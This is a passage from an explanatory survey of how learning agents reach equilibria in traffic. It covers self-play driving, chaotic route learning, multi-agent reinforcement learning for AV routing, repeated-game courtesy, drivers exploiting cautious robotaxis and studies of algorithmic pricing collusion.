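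*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) built on Gigaflow's ideas to train policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, for use there. In constructed tests, the cars crossed intersections without colliding and almost always turned from the correct lane, but they ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Copies of the same policy can justifiably rely on each other this way, but it becomes dangerous when the other driver expects the car to stop.

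Cornelisse and colleagues tried to get cars to adopt the human convention by using human driving data instead of detailed rewards. Their cars earn 1 point for reaching a destination and lose 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Training also penalises a policy when its action probabilities differ from those of a second network, which imitates human drivers. With 30 minutes of human data and the equivalent of about 63 years of simulated driving, at-fault collisions with replayed human traffic fell from 2.1% of scenarios to 0.7%. The remaining at-fault crashes were also milder, with 2.0% above 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% for policies trained without human data.

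These figures make the overall gain look larger than it was. Cars trained with 30 minutes of data left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, compared with 0.6% for cars trained without any. The cars with 30 minutes of data completed 96.8% of scenarios without colliding or leaving the road, compared with 96.7% for those without data. With 30 hours of data, the share rose to 97.6%.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from learning human conventions. Cars trained with human data took 64 steps on average to finish a scenario, and the others took 38. Slower driving would reduce crashes under almost any convention. A control group that only had to drive more slowly would help separate the two effects. The replayed drivers also can't react, so they never yield to the car or take advantage of its caution. Cars trained directly against such replays had even fewer at-fault collisions with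 them (0.2% to 0.3%), but did worse than the human-anchored cars when driving among themselves.

Researchers disagree about how closely to tie self-play to human behaviour. *SPACeR* (2025) guides self-play with a large model of human driving, because policies that only maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that imitation keeps cars close to recorded driving, while self-play could explore beyond it. The best choice probably depends on who else is on the road. A single AV among human drivers gains little from following a better convention alone, but AVs could adopt one at junctions where they make up most of the traffic.

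## What happens when travellers and vehicles learn their routes day by day?

A driver's delay at a junction depends on a few nearby vehicles, while a commuter's travel time depends on hundreds of people the commuter may never see. Commuters face the same choice of route each morning, so they can learn from one day to the next, as can automated vehicles.

The usual static prediction for route choice is the Wardrop equilibrium, which J. G. Wardrop described in 1952. Traffic is in Wardrop equilibrium when no traveller can save time by switching route. All the routes in use then take equally long, and no unused route is quicker. *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the definition treats each driver as too small to affect traffic alone. Wardrop equilibrium is in effect a Nash equilibrium for a very large number of drivers.

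The system optimum is the division of traffic with the lowest total travel time, and it may not be an equilibrium. Suppose one route always takes an hour and another takes x hours, where x is the share of travellers using it. The second route never takes longer than the first, so at equilibrium everyone uses it and the average trip takes an hour. If half the travellers used each route, the average would fall to 45 minutes, but any traveller on the slower route could save half an hour by switching.

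Selfish travellers can fail to find the system optimum even on a network where it is the only equilibrium and so no such conflict arises.

### Two equal routes

Let the two routes have travel times x and 1 − x, where x is again the share of travellers on the first. At the only Wardrop equilibrium, half the travellers use each route and every trip takes 0.5. This split is also the system optimum.

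Each traveller picks a route at random, with probabilities that depend on experience. At the end of the day, everyone learns what both routes cost, multiplies the probability of each route by e^(−η × cost), and rescales the two numbers so that they sum to 1. The step size η sets how strongly travellers react to one day's costs. If they all start with the same probabilities, the share on the first route changes as follows:

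x ← x e^(−ηx) / [ x e^(−ηx) + (1 − x) e^(−η(1 − x)) ]

Near the equal split, this rule multiplies any imbalance by about 1 − η/2 each day. At η = 1, the imbalance halves each day. At η = 3, it also halves but switches sides, so a share of 60% becomes 45%, then 52%, then 49%. At η = 4, a 60–40 split becomes roughly 40–60 the next day, and at any larger η a small imbalance grows.

At η = 6, a share of 51% leads to 48%, 54%, 42%, 65%, 23%, 88%, 7% and 93% on the following days. From then on, the share alternates between about 93% and 7%, because everyone sees that yesterday's busy route was slow and almost everyone switches to the other one.

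Each route's average share over two days is still 50%, so a month's traffic counts would match the predicted split exactly. But most travellers are on the crowded route every day, and the mean cost is about 0.87 instead of 0.5. This is not an equilibrium, because a traveller who stayed on either route would average 0.5, and one who always took the less crowded route would average 0.07.

### From cycles to chaos

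The reweighting rule is a standard learning method called multiplicative weights. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) proved in *The route to chaos in routing games* that the example is typical of this method. When two routes are equally good and both have some traffic at the start, traffic converges to the equal split for any η up to 4. Above 4, almost every starting point leads to a two-day cycle. As η grows further, the mean cost approaches 1, which is twice the optimum and the worst possible. The price of anarchy stays at 1 throughout because it covers only equilibria.

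In their model, η combines the learning rate with the number of travellers. If travel times rise in proportion to traffic, doubling the traffic has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Any fixed learning rate, however small, is therefore too high for a sufficiently busy network. Chotibut and colleagues show that even if travellers react less and less over time, a large population may first go through a very long unstable period. If demand also keeps growing, the instability may never end.

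More complicated patterns appear when the routes differ. Suppose their costs are 2x/3 and 4(1 − x)/3. At equilibrium, two-thirds of travellers take the first route, which is again the system optimum. This equilibrium becomes unstable once η exceeds 4.5. At large enough step sizes, the system has cycles of every length and exhibits Li–Yorke chaos, meaning that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together but always separate again.

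Typical traffic can look regular despite this kind of chaos. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that covers the two-thirds example. When the step size η is very large, almost every starting point leads to a three-day cycle in which nearly everyone takes the first route on two days and the second route on one, though chaotic starting points still exist. At other step sizes, typical traffic never repeats, but its long-run average cost can still be calculated.

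Average flow matches the equilibrium in all these cases, for a simple reason. Each day, the logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x) changes by an amount proportional to the gap between x and its equilibrium share b. The log-odds stay within fixed limits, so the gaps above and below b have to cancel out in the long run. Costs don't cancel in the same way, because more people are on a route on the days when it is slow. Chotibut and colleagues derive the formula

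average cost / optimal cost = 1 + Var(x) / [ b(1 − b) ]

where Var(x) is the variance of the daily share. In the 93–7 cycle, the ratio is about 1.74. Average counts therefore can't reveal whether traffic has reached equilibrium, but the variation from day to day can.

These results also hold when travellers learn differently from one another. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025), travellers learn at different speeds and start with different beliefs, and fast learning still leads to chaos when the routes differ. The population's average flow converges to its equilibrium value, although an individual traveller's average behaviour may not converge.

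Checking that traffic recovers from a small disturbance is not always enough either, because it may not recover from a larger one. In *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021) studied a broader family of learning rules. Under one of these rules, traffic that starts near the equilibrium returns to it, but traffic on the same two routes that starts further away ends up in a cycle or in chaos.

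Real commuters may not react strongly enough for any of this to happen. The 2021 paper cites experiments in which people adapted faster than the standard guarantees for such rules allow, but this doesn't show that drivers exceed the threshold on a particular road. The model also assumes that everyone learns the cost of both routes and reconsiders every night. Habit and ignorance of the other route would weaken the reaction, much as a smaller step size would.

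### Ten learning cars and a yield sign

Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, studied a different failure, in which learners drift instead of swinging back and forth. They used SUMO to simulate 22 drivers who make the same trip every day. One route is shorter but ends at a yield sign, and the other is longer but has priority. If everyone takes the short route, there is nobody to yield to, and the average trip takes 53.1 seconds. If everyone takes the long route, the average is 65.9 seconds, but a driver who switched to the short route would have to yield to the others. Both outcomes are equilibria, but only the first is optimal.

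In each experiment, human drivers first settled into one of the equilibria over 200 simulated days. Some of them then became AVs, which drove the same way but chose their routes by reinforcement learning. Each AV's reward was the negative of its own travel time. The remaining humans kept to their routes.

When only one AV was learning, every algorithm tested soon found the best route, which was the one the human driver had been using. This is expected of a single learner in a fixed environment.

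When ten AVs learned at once, they settled on the best choice with only two of seven algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO. Both are versions of proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much each update can change an agent's behaviour. With the other five algorithms, the AVs were still choosing almost at random after 8,000 simulated days.

| | Average trip, starting from the good equilibrium (s) | Average trip, starting from the bad equilibrium (s) |
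|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | 53.1 | 65.9 |
| Ten AVs, MAPPO | 54.0 | 65.9 |
| Ten AVs, IPPO | 57.4 | 65.9 |
| Ten AVs, the other five algorithms | 67.0–71.8 | 68.5–71.3 |

The five unsuccessful algorithms started from the good equilibrium and made the average trip 26% to 35% longer. This is worse than if everyone had taken the long route, because a mixture of routes produces conflicts at the yield sign that neither equilibrium has. When the human drivers were on the priority road, though, the AVs that strayed onto the short route waited, and the humans' own trips became slightly faster.

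Even the successful algorithms took about 1,000 days to settle at the bad equilibrium and about 6,000 days, or more than 16 years of daily trips, to settle at the good one. Problems began with as few as three to five learning AVs, and centralised training did not solve them. It sometimes saved a few days, but from the good equilibrium it ended with an average trip of 75.2 seconds.

The choice of algorithm explains part of this. All five algorithms that failed learned from a memory of up to 1,600 past experiences, while the two that succeeded did not. Old experiences can mislead an AV because the other AVs were behaving differently at the time. The time to convergence also depends on the training schedule. The AVs updated their behaviour only once every 40 days, so 6,000 days amount to 150 updates.

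Years of learning would matter little if they took place in a simulator. Psarou and colleagues argue that some of it would have to happen on real streets, because no simulator reproduces human route choice well enough. This seems right for the final adjustments, but AVs that arrived with a reasonable policy would not need to start by choosing routes at random.

Real drivers would also react to the disruption. When the simulated human drivers could change routes too, IPPO and MAPPO still converged, but traffic that started at the good equilibrium moved towards the bad one. The average trip then took 70 to 72 seconds.

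### Rewarding AVs for the delay they avoid causing

When the humans stay on the short route, the AVs have only one equilibrium, so the existence of two equilibria cannot explain why they struggled in that case. In a follow-up from October 2025, *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues checked all 1,024 combinations of routes that ten AVs could choose. The only combination in which no AV could gain by switching was the one where all ten took the short route, and it was also the system optimum. Selfish AVs failed to find it in a short period of training.

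The follow-up then added a second term to each AV's reward, based on its marginal cost, the extra travel time it causes for others. The researchers measured this by rerunning the same day without the AV and recording how everyone else's travel time changed. In one example, an AV on the short route had to yield to two other AVs. The first, on the priority road, delayed it by 21 seconds, and the second, which had set off after it, delayed it by a further 9.6 seconds.

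With the new reward, the AVs came close to the optimum within about 100 days using two of the three algorithms tested. The third, a form of deep Q-learning, took about 400 days. After training, AV trips took 57–59 seconds, compared with 62–66 for selfish AVs. Human trips fell from 64–70 seconds to about 51. Counting delays to everyone in the reward, rather than only delays to other AVs, made little difference.

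The AVs gained from a less selfish reward because it gave them a clearer signal towards the same equilibrium. On this road, the route that is best for an AV is also best for everyone else, and the proof that the new term leaves the equilibrium unchanged depends on this. The assumption fails on the earlier pair of routes, one of which always takes an hour. There, counting marginal costs would move the equilibrium to the system optimum, which would help travellers as a whole but give some slower trips than others.

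The argument has two further gaps. The researchers report checking the equilibrium for weights on the social term of up to 100, but used a weight of 200 in the main experiments. The formula also caps the effect on each other vehicle at 1. If time is measured in seconds, a delay of 1.2 seconds counts as 0.83 and a delay of 21 seconds counts as 1. The AVs would then learn to delay fewer vehicles, which isn't quite the same as causing less delay.

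The method had a much smaller effect on a realistic network. In a simulation of the French town of Saint-Arnoult, with 111 travellers, ten of them in AVs, total travel time fell from 27,494 to 27,489 seconds. The standard deviation between runs with selfish AVs was about 16 seconds, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Six of the ten AVs had shorter trips, but most of the fleet's total gain came from one AV that saved 7 seconds on a 400-second trip. Training was short and the social term had a much smaller weight there, so the test doesn't show what the method could achieve.

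The reward is also hard to compute outside a simulator, because nobody can rerun a real morning's traffic without one of the cars. AVs would have to estimate their marginal costs, which again requires a good model of how people drive.

### A ramp where learning matches the prediction

In a study of weaving ramps, the learned outcome matches the static equilibrium. A weaving ramp is a stretch of motorway where an off-ramp closely follows an on-ramp, so vehicles joining and leaving have to cross paths. Drivers going straight on in the lane beside the ramps can stay in the conflict or move over a lane to avoid it. This choice of lane works like a choice between two routes because each option becomes slower as more drivers take it.

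*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, April 2026) analyses the static version and proves that the ramp has exactly one Wardrop equilibrium when all drivers are selfish. Wang, He and Li fitted the model's costs to 415 SUMO simulations, and its predictions closely matched 320 others. In the cases they studied, too few drivers stay in their lane, because those who bypass ignore the delay they cause in the next lane.

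They then let a central controller choose the AVs' lanes to minimise everyone's total delay. In their numerical example, this did not reduce delay until about 60% of the through vehicles beside the ramps were AVs. Delay then fell, reaching its minimum at about 70%.

Both thresholds follow from the model. If 60% of selfish drivers would stay anyway, an AV that stays lets a human driver bypass instead, and the overall split remains the same. Once AVs make up more than 60% of vehicles, every human driver is already bypassing, so each additional AV that stays changes the split. The benefit ends at 70% because that is the optimal share of vehicles staying. Below the first threshold, nobody's delay changes in the model, because the split is the same as before and both options still have equal delays, although Wang and colleagues say that human drivers exploit the AVs there.

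In September 2026, Paul, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics for Mixed Autonomy Weaving Ramps*, replaced the static calculation with 1,000 learning vehicles. Each vehicle stays in its lane with probability π, which it adjusts after every round:

π ← π + η π(1 − π)(cost of bypassing − cost of staying)

Human drivers count only their own delay, while AVs also give some weight to marginal costs. With human drivers alone, the learned split, the calculated equilibrium and a separate SUMO simulation agreed to within 1% to 2%. With AVs added, the learning vehicles also reproduced the two thresholds.

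Paul and colleagues prove that the learning converges, but only for a simplified equation in which all vehicles have roughly the same probability of staying. That assumption fits identical human drivers, but in mixed traffic altruistic AVs learn to stay while many humans learn to bypass, so their probabilities differ. The simplified equation also implies that total delay starts to fall with the first altruistic AV, which contradicts both the static theory and the simulation. So for mixed traffic, the evidence that learning reaches the static prediction comes from the simulation, not the proof.

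When few vehicles in the simulation were AVs, the AVs had to learn slowly to avoid lasting oscillations. Larger fleets could learn faster. They also recovered sooner when the traffic suddenly changed, taking only a few rounds when at least 70% of vehicles were AVs, compared with 30 to 40 rounds when 40% to 50% were. The study covers a single ramp, and its cost model suits flowing traffic better than queues.

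### Why some learners settle and others do not

Step size accounts for much of the difference between the ramp and the two-route example. Near equilibrium, the two learning rules respond to a cost difference in the same way, so their step sizes can be compared after adjusting for how steeply costs rise. Paul and colleagues used a step size of 0.08. For selfish drivers with the fitted costs, this corresponds to an η of about 0.2 to 0.3 in the two-route example, well below the limit of 4, so one would expect convergence. But the researchers chose this value, and it isn't evidence of how quickly real drivers or commercial AVs would react.

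The number of learners matters mainly because of how much they disturb one another. A thousand vehicles learned successfully at the ramp, while ten struggled at the yield sign. At the ramp, each vehicle learns how both options turned out, and one vehicle trying the other option changes the split by at most a tenth of a percentage point. At the yield sign, an AV learns only how long its own route took, and a single car trying the other route can delay it by 21 seconds. The AV therefore can't easily tell whether it chose badly or another AV was exploring.

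Putting one controller in charge of the whole fleet stops AVs from learning against each other, but the outcome depends on the controller's objective. Jamróz and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers on two routes and replaced some of them with a centrally controlled fleet. Traffic settled again in most cases. When the fleet minimised its own travel time, a small fleet gained partly by slowing human drivers down, while a large one made everyone faster. The change came at a fleet share of around 25%. A fleet designed to slow human drivers down could do so by keeping traffic unsettled, because it adapted at once and they adapted gradually.

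Rewarding travellers for considering others can also cause instability. If travellers in the two-route example also counted the delay they impose on others, they would judge the routes by 2x and 2(1 − x) instead of x and 1 − x. The equilibrium would still be the equal split, but travellers would react twice as strongly to any imbalance, so the largest safe step size would fall from 4 to 2. At η = 3, the share on each route would end up alternating between 93% and 7%, whereas selfish travellers settle at the equal split. Marginal costs probably helped at the yield sign because the AVs there were getting too weak a signal. Where travellers already overreact, designers who add marginal costs would also have to reduce the step size.

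## What does repeated interaction add to a single encounter?

Two drivers who meet repeatedly can reward or punish each other, because each can base today's choice on what the other did last time. This creates equilibria that a single encounter doesn't have. A commuter choosing a route responds to traffic as a whole and can't reward or punish any particular driver.

### Taking turns

Suppose the same two drivers meet every morning at the one-lane gap, where going first is worth 3 and yielding is worth 1. If they take turns going first, each averages 2, as with a traffic signal.

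Taking turns is an equilibrium no matter how little the drivers care about the future. Each day, one car goes and the other yields, which is an equilibrium of the one-shot game, so a driver who broke the pattern would do worse that day and gain nothing later. The drivers only have to remember whose turn it is.

In practice, people often fail to take turns. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, had pairs of people remotely drive small robot cars towards each other on a one-lane track, ten times in a row. Faster drivers earned more, and leaving the track cut a car's speed by 75%, so taking turns paid better than both swerving. The 15 pairs who had no driving aids and no way to communicate took turns in only 8 of 150 rounds. Another 15 pairs, who could send the messages "Go ahead" and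 "Thank you", took turns in 37 of 150.

Pairs whose cars swerved automatically at the last moment never took turns. Automatic steering had changed the game, because a driver facing someone who wouldn't swerve now lost no more by driving straight on than by giving way. When both groups could send messages, these pairs earned 65 cents a round, compared with 56 for unassisted pairs. When the researchers switched the steering off halfway through, drivers did not give way significantly more often, so their behaviour seems to have depended on past rounds as well as on the current payoffs. A follow-up study, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), found that a more realistic setting encouraged reciprocity, but that automatic steering outweighed this effect.

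### Courtesy that depends on a threat

Some useful behaviour isn't an equilibrium of the one-shot game. Suppose two drivers approach a merge, and each can be courteous or push in.

| | Second driver is courteous | Second driver pushes |
|---|---|---|
| First driver is courteous | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First driver pushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each driver does better by pushing whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other is courteous and 1 instead of 0 if the other pushes. In the only one-shot equilibrium, both push and get 1, although both would get 3 if they were courteous. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma.

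Now suppose that the drivers meet again and again, and that each follows the rule "be courteous until someone pushes, then push forever". With a discount factor of δ from one meeting to the next, a driver's total payoff is

- from staying courteous: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- from pushing now: 4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1 − δ)

Courtesy is at least as good as pushing if 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. Pushing gains 1 today and loses 2 at every later meeting, so even fairly impatient drivers do better to stay courteous. The threat to push forever is credible because pushing is the best response to a driver who always pushes.

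If drivers sometimes misread each other, permanent retaliation means that one mistake ends courtesy for good. Drivers could instead retaliate once and then return to courtesy. A driver who pushes would then gain 1 today and lose 2 only at the next meeting, so courtesy would require δ to be at least 1/2, which is more patience than permanent retaliation requires.

Courtesy also breaks down if both drivers know which meeting will be their last. Neither has a reason to be courteous then, so a threat to push at the last meeting can't deter pushing at the one before, and so on back to the first. Taking turns at the gap avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on threats.

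### The folk theorem

The merge is an example of a general result called the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. The theorem concerns games that repeat without a known end. It considers any average payoffs that the players could achieve through some pattern of play, provided that each player gets more than the others could hold that player down to. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium of the repeated game produces those averages. (Versions of the theorem differ in their technical conditions.)

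At the merge, a driver can always get at least 1 by pushing, so any achievable pair of average payoffs qualifies if both are above 1. Many of these pairs are worse than mutual courtesy. For example, the drivers could alternate, with one pushing and the other being courteous at each meeting, for an average of 2 each. Permanent retaliation sustains this pattern too, with the same threshold of 1/3. If δ is at least about 0.77, it also sustains a pattern in which one driver pushes at every second meeting and the other is always courteous, for averages of about 3.5 and 1.5. Both drivers pushing every time remains an equilibrium at any δ.

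Repetition therefore makes good outcomes possible but does not make them likely. It also makes equilibrium selection harder, because both games have infinitely many equilibria when they are repeated and the players are patient enough, whereas the one-shot merge has one and the one-shot gap has three.

### Most drivers never meet again

Suppose that after each merge, two drivers meet again with probability r and otherwise never do. Future payoffs then count only if the drivers meet again, so δr replaces δ and courtesy requires δr ≥ 1/3. With δ = 0.99, r must be at least 34%. Neighbours who share a narrow lane might satisfy that condition. If two drivers on a motorway have a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting again, a driver who pushes gains 1 now and loses about 0.002 in expected future payoffs. Courtesy would also require the drivers to recognise each other.

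Taking turns fails among strangers for a simpler reason, which is that there was no last time to tell them whose turn it is.

Strangers could still enforce courtesy as a community. In 1992, the economist Michihiro Kandori showed that cooperation can survive in a fixed population of anonymous players if anyone who meets a defector starts defecting against everyone. At the merge, a driver who has been pushed would push the next driver, who would push another, until the pushing reached the driver who started it. This works only if drivers lose enough by being courteous to a pusher that they push others in turn.

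If 1,000 drivers pair up at random in each round and one of them starts pushing, the number of pushers roughly doubles each round at first, and most of the drivers are pushing after ten rounds. By a rough calculation, the prospect of this spread deters the first push if δ is at least about 0.89, or just under 0.95 for a million drivers. Drivers who merge every day may well be that patient.

The more serious problem is that one mistake has the same effect as one deliberate push. Among a million drivers, a single misunderstanding would lead most of them to push after about 20 rounds. Real driving customs survive far more violations than that. Shirado and colleagues mention the "Pittsburgh left", a local custom in which the first driver turning left at a new green light goes ahead of oncoming traffic. The threat that one push would spread to all drivers can't plausibly explain why this custom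 lasts.

Kandori also showed that cooperation is easier to sustain if players carry a visible label that reflects their past conduct. Number plates identify cars, but human drivers have no practical way to look up how a stranger behaved at the last merge.

### Why a fleet is a repeated player

Robotaxis are different because they are easy to recognise and a fleet runs on shared software. Someone meeting a particular robotaxi for the first time may have met the same driving policy many times before. The operator can also change that policy everywhere at once. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 over problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections, and fixed the problems with a software update.

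If the operator kept a record of drivers who pushed in, every car in the fleet could retaliate. Suppose a driver meets the fleet at one merge in a hundred, and δ is 0.99 from one merge to the next. By pushing in front of a robotaxi, the driver gains 1 but loses 2 at each later meeting with the fleet. The expected loss is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 1.98, so the driver does better by not pushing in, even if they never see the same car twice. But the operator would have to identify individual drivers and program its cars to retaliate, which raises privacy and safety concerns.

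Without such records, a fleet can still have a general reputation. At the gap, the fleet would benefit from a reputation for always going first, because the other driver's best response is to yield. At the merge, the other driver's best response is to push, whether the fleet's cars are always courteous or always push. No fixed policy can therefore produce courtesy there, so the fleet's behaviour has to depend on what the other driver does.

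A reputation for caution could have the opposite effect at the gap, because other drivers could learn to go first every time. *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023) suggests that some drivers might become "combative" towards AVs known for strictly putting safety first. That was a conjecture used to design a simulation, but there is also some evidence from people.

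### Do people take advantage of cautious cars?

The clearest evidence of learning comes from an online game in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019). In the game, 55 people each played 20 rounds against a virtual self-driving car at a one-lane bridge. The car closer to the bridge had right of way, but a player could force the self-driving car to back off. Players earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took.

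In the control group, the car always backed off to avoid a collision. Sixteen of the 18 players forced it back at least once, and all 16 did it again. When a player in the other group forced the car back, it retaliated in the next round by crossing so slowly that the player could earn no more than 2 cents. It then returned to normal if the player had not forced it back again. Of the 31 players in this group who forced the car back once, 17 did it again.

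The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the retaliating car also honked, so the retaliation may not explain all of it. People also met the same car every time, with no other traffic and no risk of injury. The experiment shows that people can learn to exploit a cautious car, but not how often they do so on roads.

Evidence from real traffic is harder to interpret. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* compared 706 cut-ins by human drivers in front of Waymo cars with 3,172 in front of human-driven cars. The median gap was 7.58 metres for Waymo cars and 9.57 metres for human-driven cars. The difference remained when the study compared only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. However, gaps under 5 metres were less common in front of Waymo cars, at 9% compared with 14%.

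The study suggests that drivers may be exploiting the AV's caution, or may feel safer because it brakes reliably. Relative speed is another possible explanation. Drivers cutting in were typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo car, but only 4 km/h faster than a human-driven one, and a car that is pulling away needs less room behind it. The speed-matched comparison didn't account for this difference in relative speed. The recordings also don't follow individual drivers over time, so they can't show whether anyone learned to cut in more closely.

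In *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, a study for the US road-safety agency, Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026) tested whether a "self-driving" label alone changes how other drivers behave. In 2019, they drove a Cadillac on Maryland highways with and without "self-driving" signs. Close cut-ins made up 13.5% of lane changes in front of the car with signs and 11.8% without them. Neither this difference nor the difference in tailgating was statistically significant.

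Jenness and colleagues think most of these drivers had probably never encountered an AV. Their result therefore suggests that people didn't start out treating AVs as easy targets, but it provides little evidence about what they would learn from experience. Repeating the study in a city with many robotaxis would test that better.

Engineers are already designing countermeasures to bullying. Hu, Lian and Wang (2024) developed a cruise-control system that speeds up to close the gap when it expects a hesitant driver to cut in, and yields to an aggressive one. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How do lane-keeping autonomous vehicles avoid being bullied*, tested a similar idea with human drivers in the loop. Both projects assume that bullying happens and don't measure how common it is. A system that yields only to aggressive drivers could also make bullying worse, because it gives drivers who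 encounter it repeatedly a reason to drive aggressively.

#### Robotaxis become more assertive

Waymo has confirmed that it made its cars less timid. Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at the company, said it had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco's busy traffic and that overly passive cars are disruptive. His reported reasons did not include other drivers taking advantage of the cars.

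The rest of Bindley's evidence is mostly anecdotal. One driver saw two Waymo cars change lanes together in a tunnel, and a pedestrian said a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had walked past its front. These accounts fit Ludwick's description, but they don't measure how much the cars changed or whether human drivers now yield to them more often. Waymo first released the dataset behind the cut-in study in 2021, well before Bindley's reporting, so comparing it with newer recordings could show whether drivers leave more room for the more assertive cars.

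### Pricing software that stays above the one-shot equilibrium

The best-studied case of learners doing better than the one-shot equilibrium comes from pricing. In a 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues had two Q-learning programs set prices for competing products over many rounds. Each program chose its price based on both prices in the previous round. The one-shot equilibrium price was about 1.47, and the price that would maximise the sellers' joint profit was about 1.92. The programs learned to charge well above the equilibrium price, so both sellers earned more at their customers' expense.

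Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price too, and both prices later returned to their earlier level. The researchers interpreted this as a scheme of reward and punishment, much like the retaliation that sustains courtesy at the merge.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the high prices and the response to a price cut in 1,024 pairs of programs. On average, prices settled about two-thirds of the way from the one-shot equilibrium to the joint-profit price. But further tests cast doubt on the punishment explanation:

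- The other program usually cut its price after a forced price rise as well, which is an odd response to a rival that has become more cooperative.
- In 89% of pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point, so they would have recovered from any disturbance.
- When a program faced an opponent that kept its price high until undercut and then punished forever, it undercut that opponent within four rounds 77% of the time.

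A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, which agrees with the original study. But the best possible deviation against a partner whose strategy was frozen raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average. Both programs were playing their best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs. In a check on five pairs trained with the original study's stopping rule, the average gain was still 10.4%.

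The learned outcome therefore beat the one-shot equilibrium without being an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the folk theorem doesn't explain it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that prices stay high because the programs stop exploring before they discover the profitable deviations.

Other research also finds high prices without threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes algorithms that can't remember enough to punish a rival but still reach high prices when their exploration is limited. Feedback also affects prices, as it affected outcomes in route choice. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) cites a comparison of Q-learners without memory of past rounds, in which full feedback led to competitive prices and partial feedback led to higher ones.

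*Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites a study of real markets in which pricing software raised petrol stations' margins only where there was more than one station. This suggests that the software weakened competition instead of just setting prices more skilfully. But the study doesn't show how, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

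The result most relevant to driving is about agents that have not interacted before. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso took programs that had learned in different pairs, stopped their learning and matched them with one another. The excess of prices over the one-shot equilibrium shrank by 80%. Calvano and colleagues had let rematched programs keep learning, and high prices partly recovered, but only after tens of thousands of rounds.

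Driving policies are far more complex than these pricing programs, which choose prices using a table of 225 situations, so the comparison is only suggestive. But cars that two companies had trained separately would also have no experience with each other. Any courtesy that a fleet had learned among its own cars might not carry over to the other company's cars, and the companies would have to test for this before the fleets met on public roads.

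## Why does learning settle on one equilibrium and not another?

When a game has several equilibria, the one learners reach can depend on where they start, how often they make mistakes, how fast each side adapts and how their algorithms work. A game with one rewarding option and one safe option illustrates this.

Suppose two drivers approach a merge. Each can keep up speed and rely on the other to cooperate (A), or slow down early (B).

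| | Second driver chooses A | Second driver chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First driver chooses A | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| First driver chooses B | 3, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both drivers choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B, but only the first is Pareto-efficient. However, a driver who chooses A gets nothing if the other chooses B, while a driver who chooses B always gets at least 3. If the other driver chooses A with probability p, A gives 5p on average and B gives 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p, so A is better only if p is above 2/3.

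B is the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning it is the better choice for a driver who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option. Such a driver expects a payoff of 3.5 from B and 2.5 from A.

### Where the learners start

Suppose each driver expects the other to choose A as often as in the past, and picks the best response. If each has seen the other choose A in 7 of 10 encounters, both choose A, and the record rises to 8 of 11. If each has seen it in only 6 of 10, both choose B, and the record falls to 6 of 11. In each case, the drivers' choices reinforce the expectation that led to them. They reach the efficient equilibrium only if they start out expecting A with a probability above 2/3.

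Reinforcement learning usually starts below that threshold. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that untrained agents choose almost at random, and that many training methods reward them for staying random for a while. Each agent then learns that the risky option earns a low reward with a random partner and chooses it less often, which further lowers the partner's reward for choosing it. In their tests on games of this kind, several widely used algorithms ended at the worse equilibrium.

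The starting point also mattered at the yield sign, where the AVs using the MAPPO algorithm ended up near whichever equilibrium the human drivers had already reached.

### Rare mistakes

Learners who sometimes make mistakes can leave an equilibrium, and some equilibria are harder to leave than others. In 1993, H. Peyton Young and, separately, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob used this idea to predict long-run behaviour. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time learners spend there does not shrink to zero as mistakes become arbitrarily rare.

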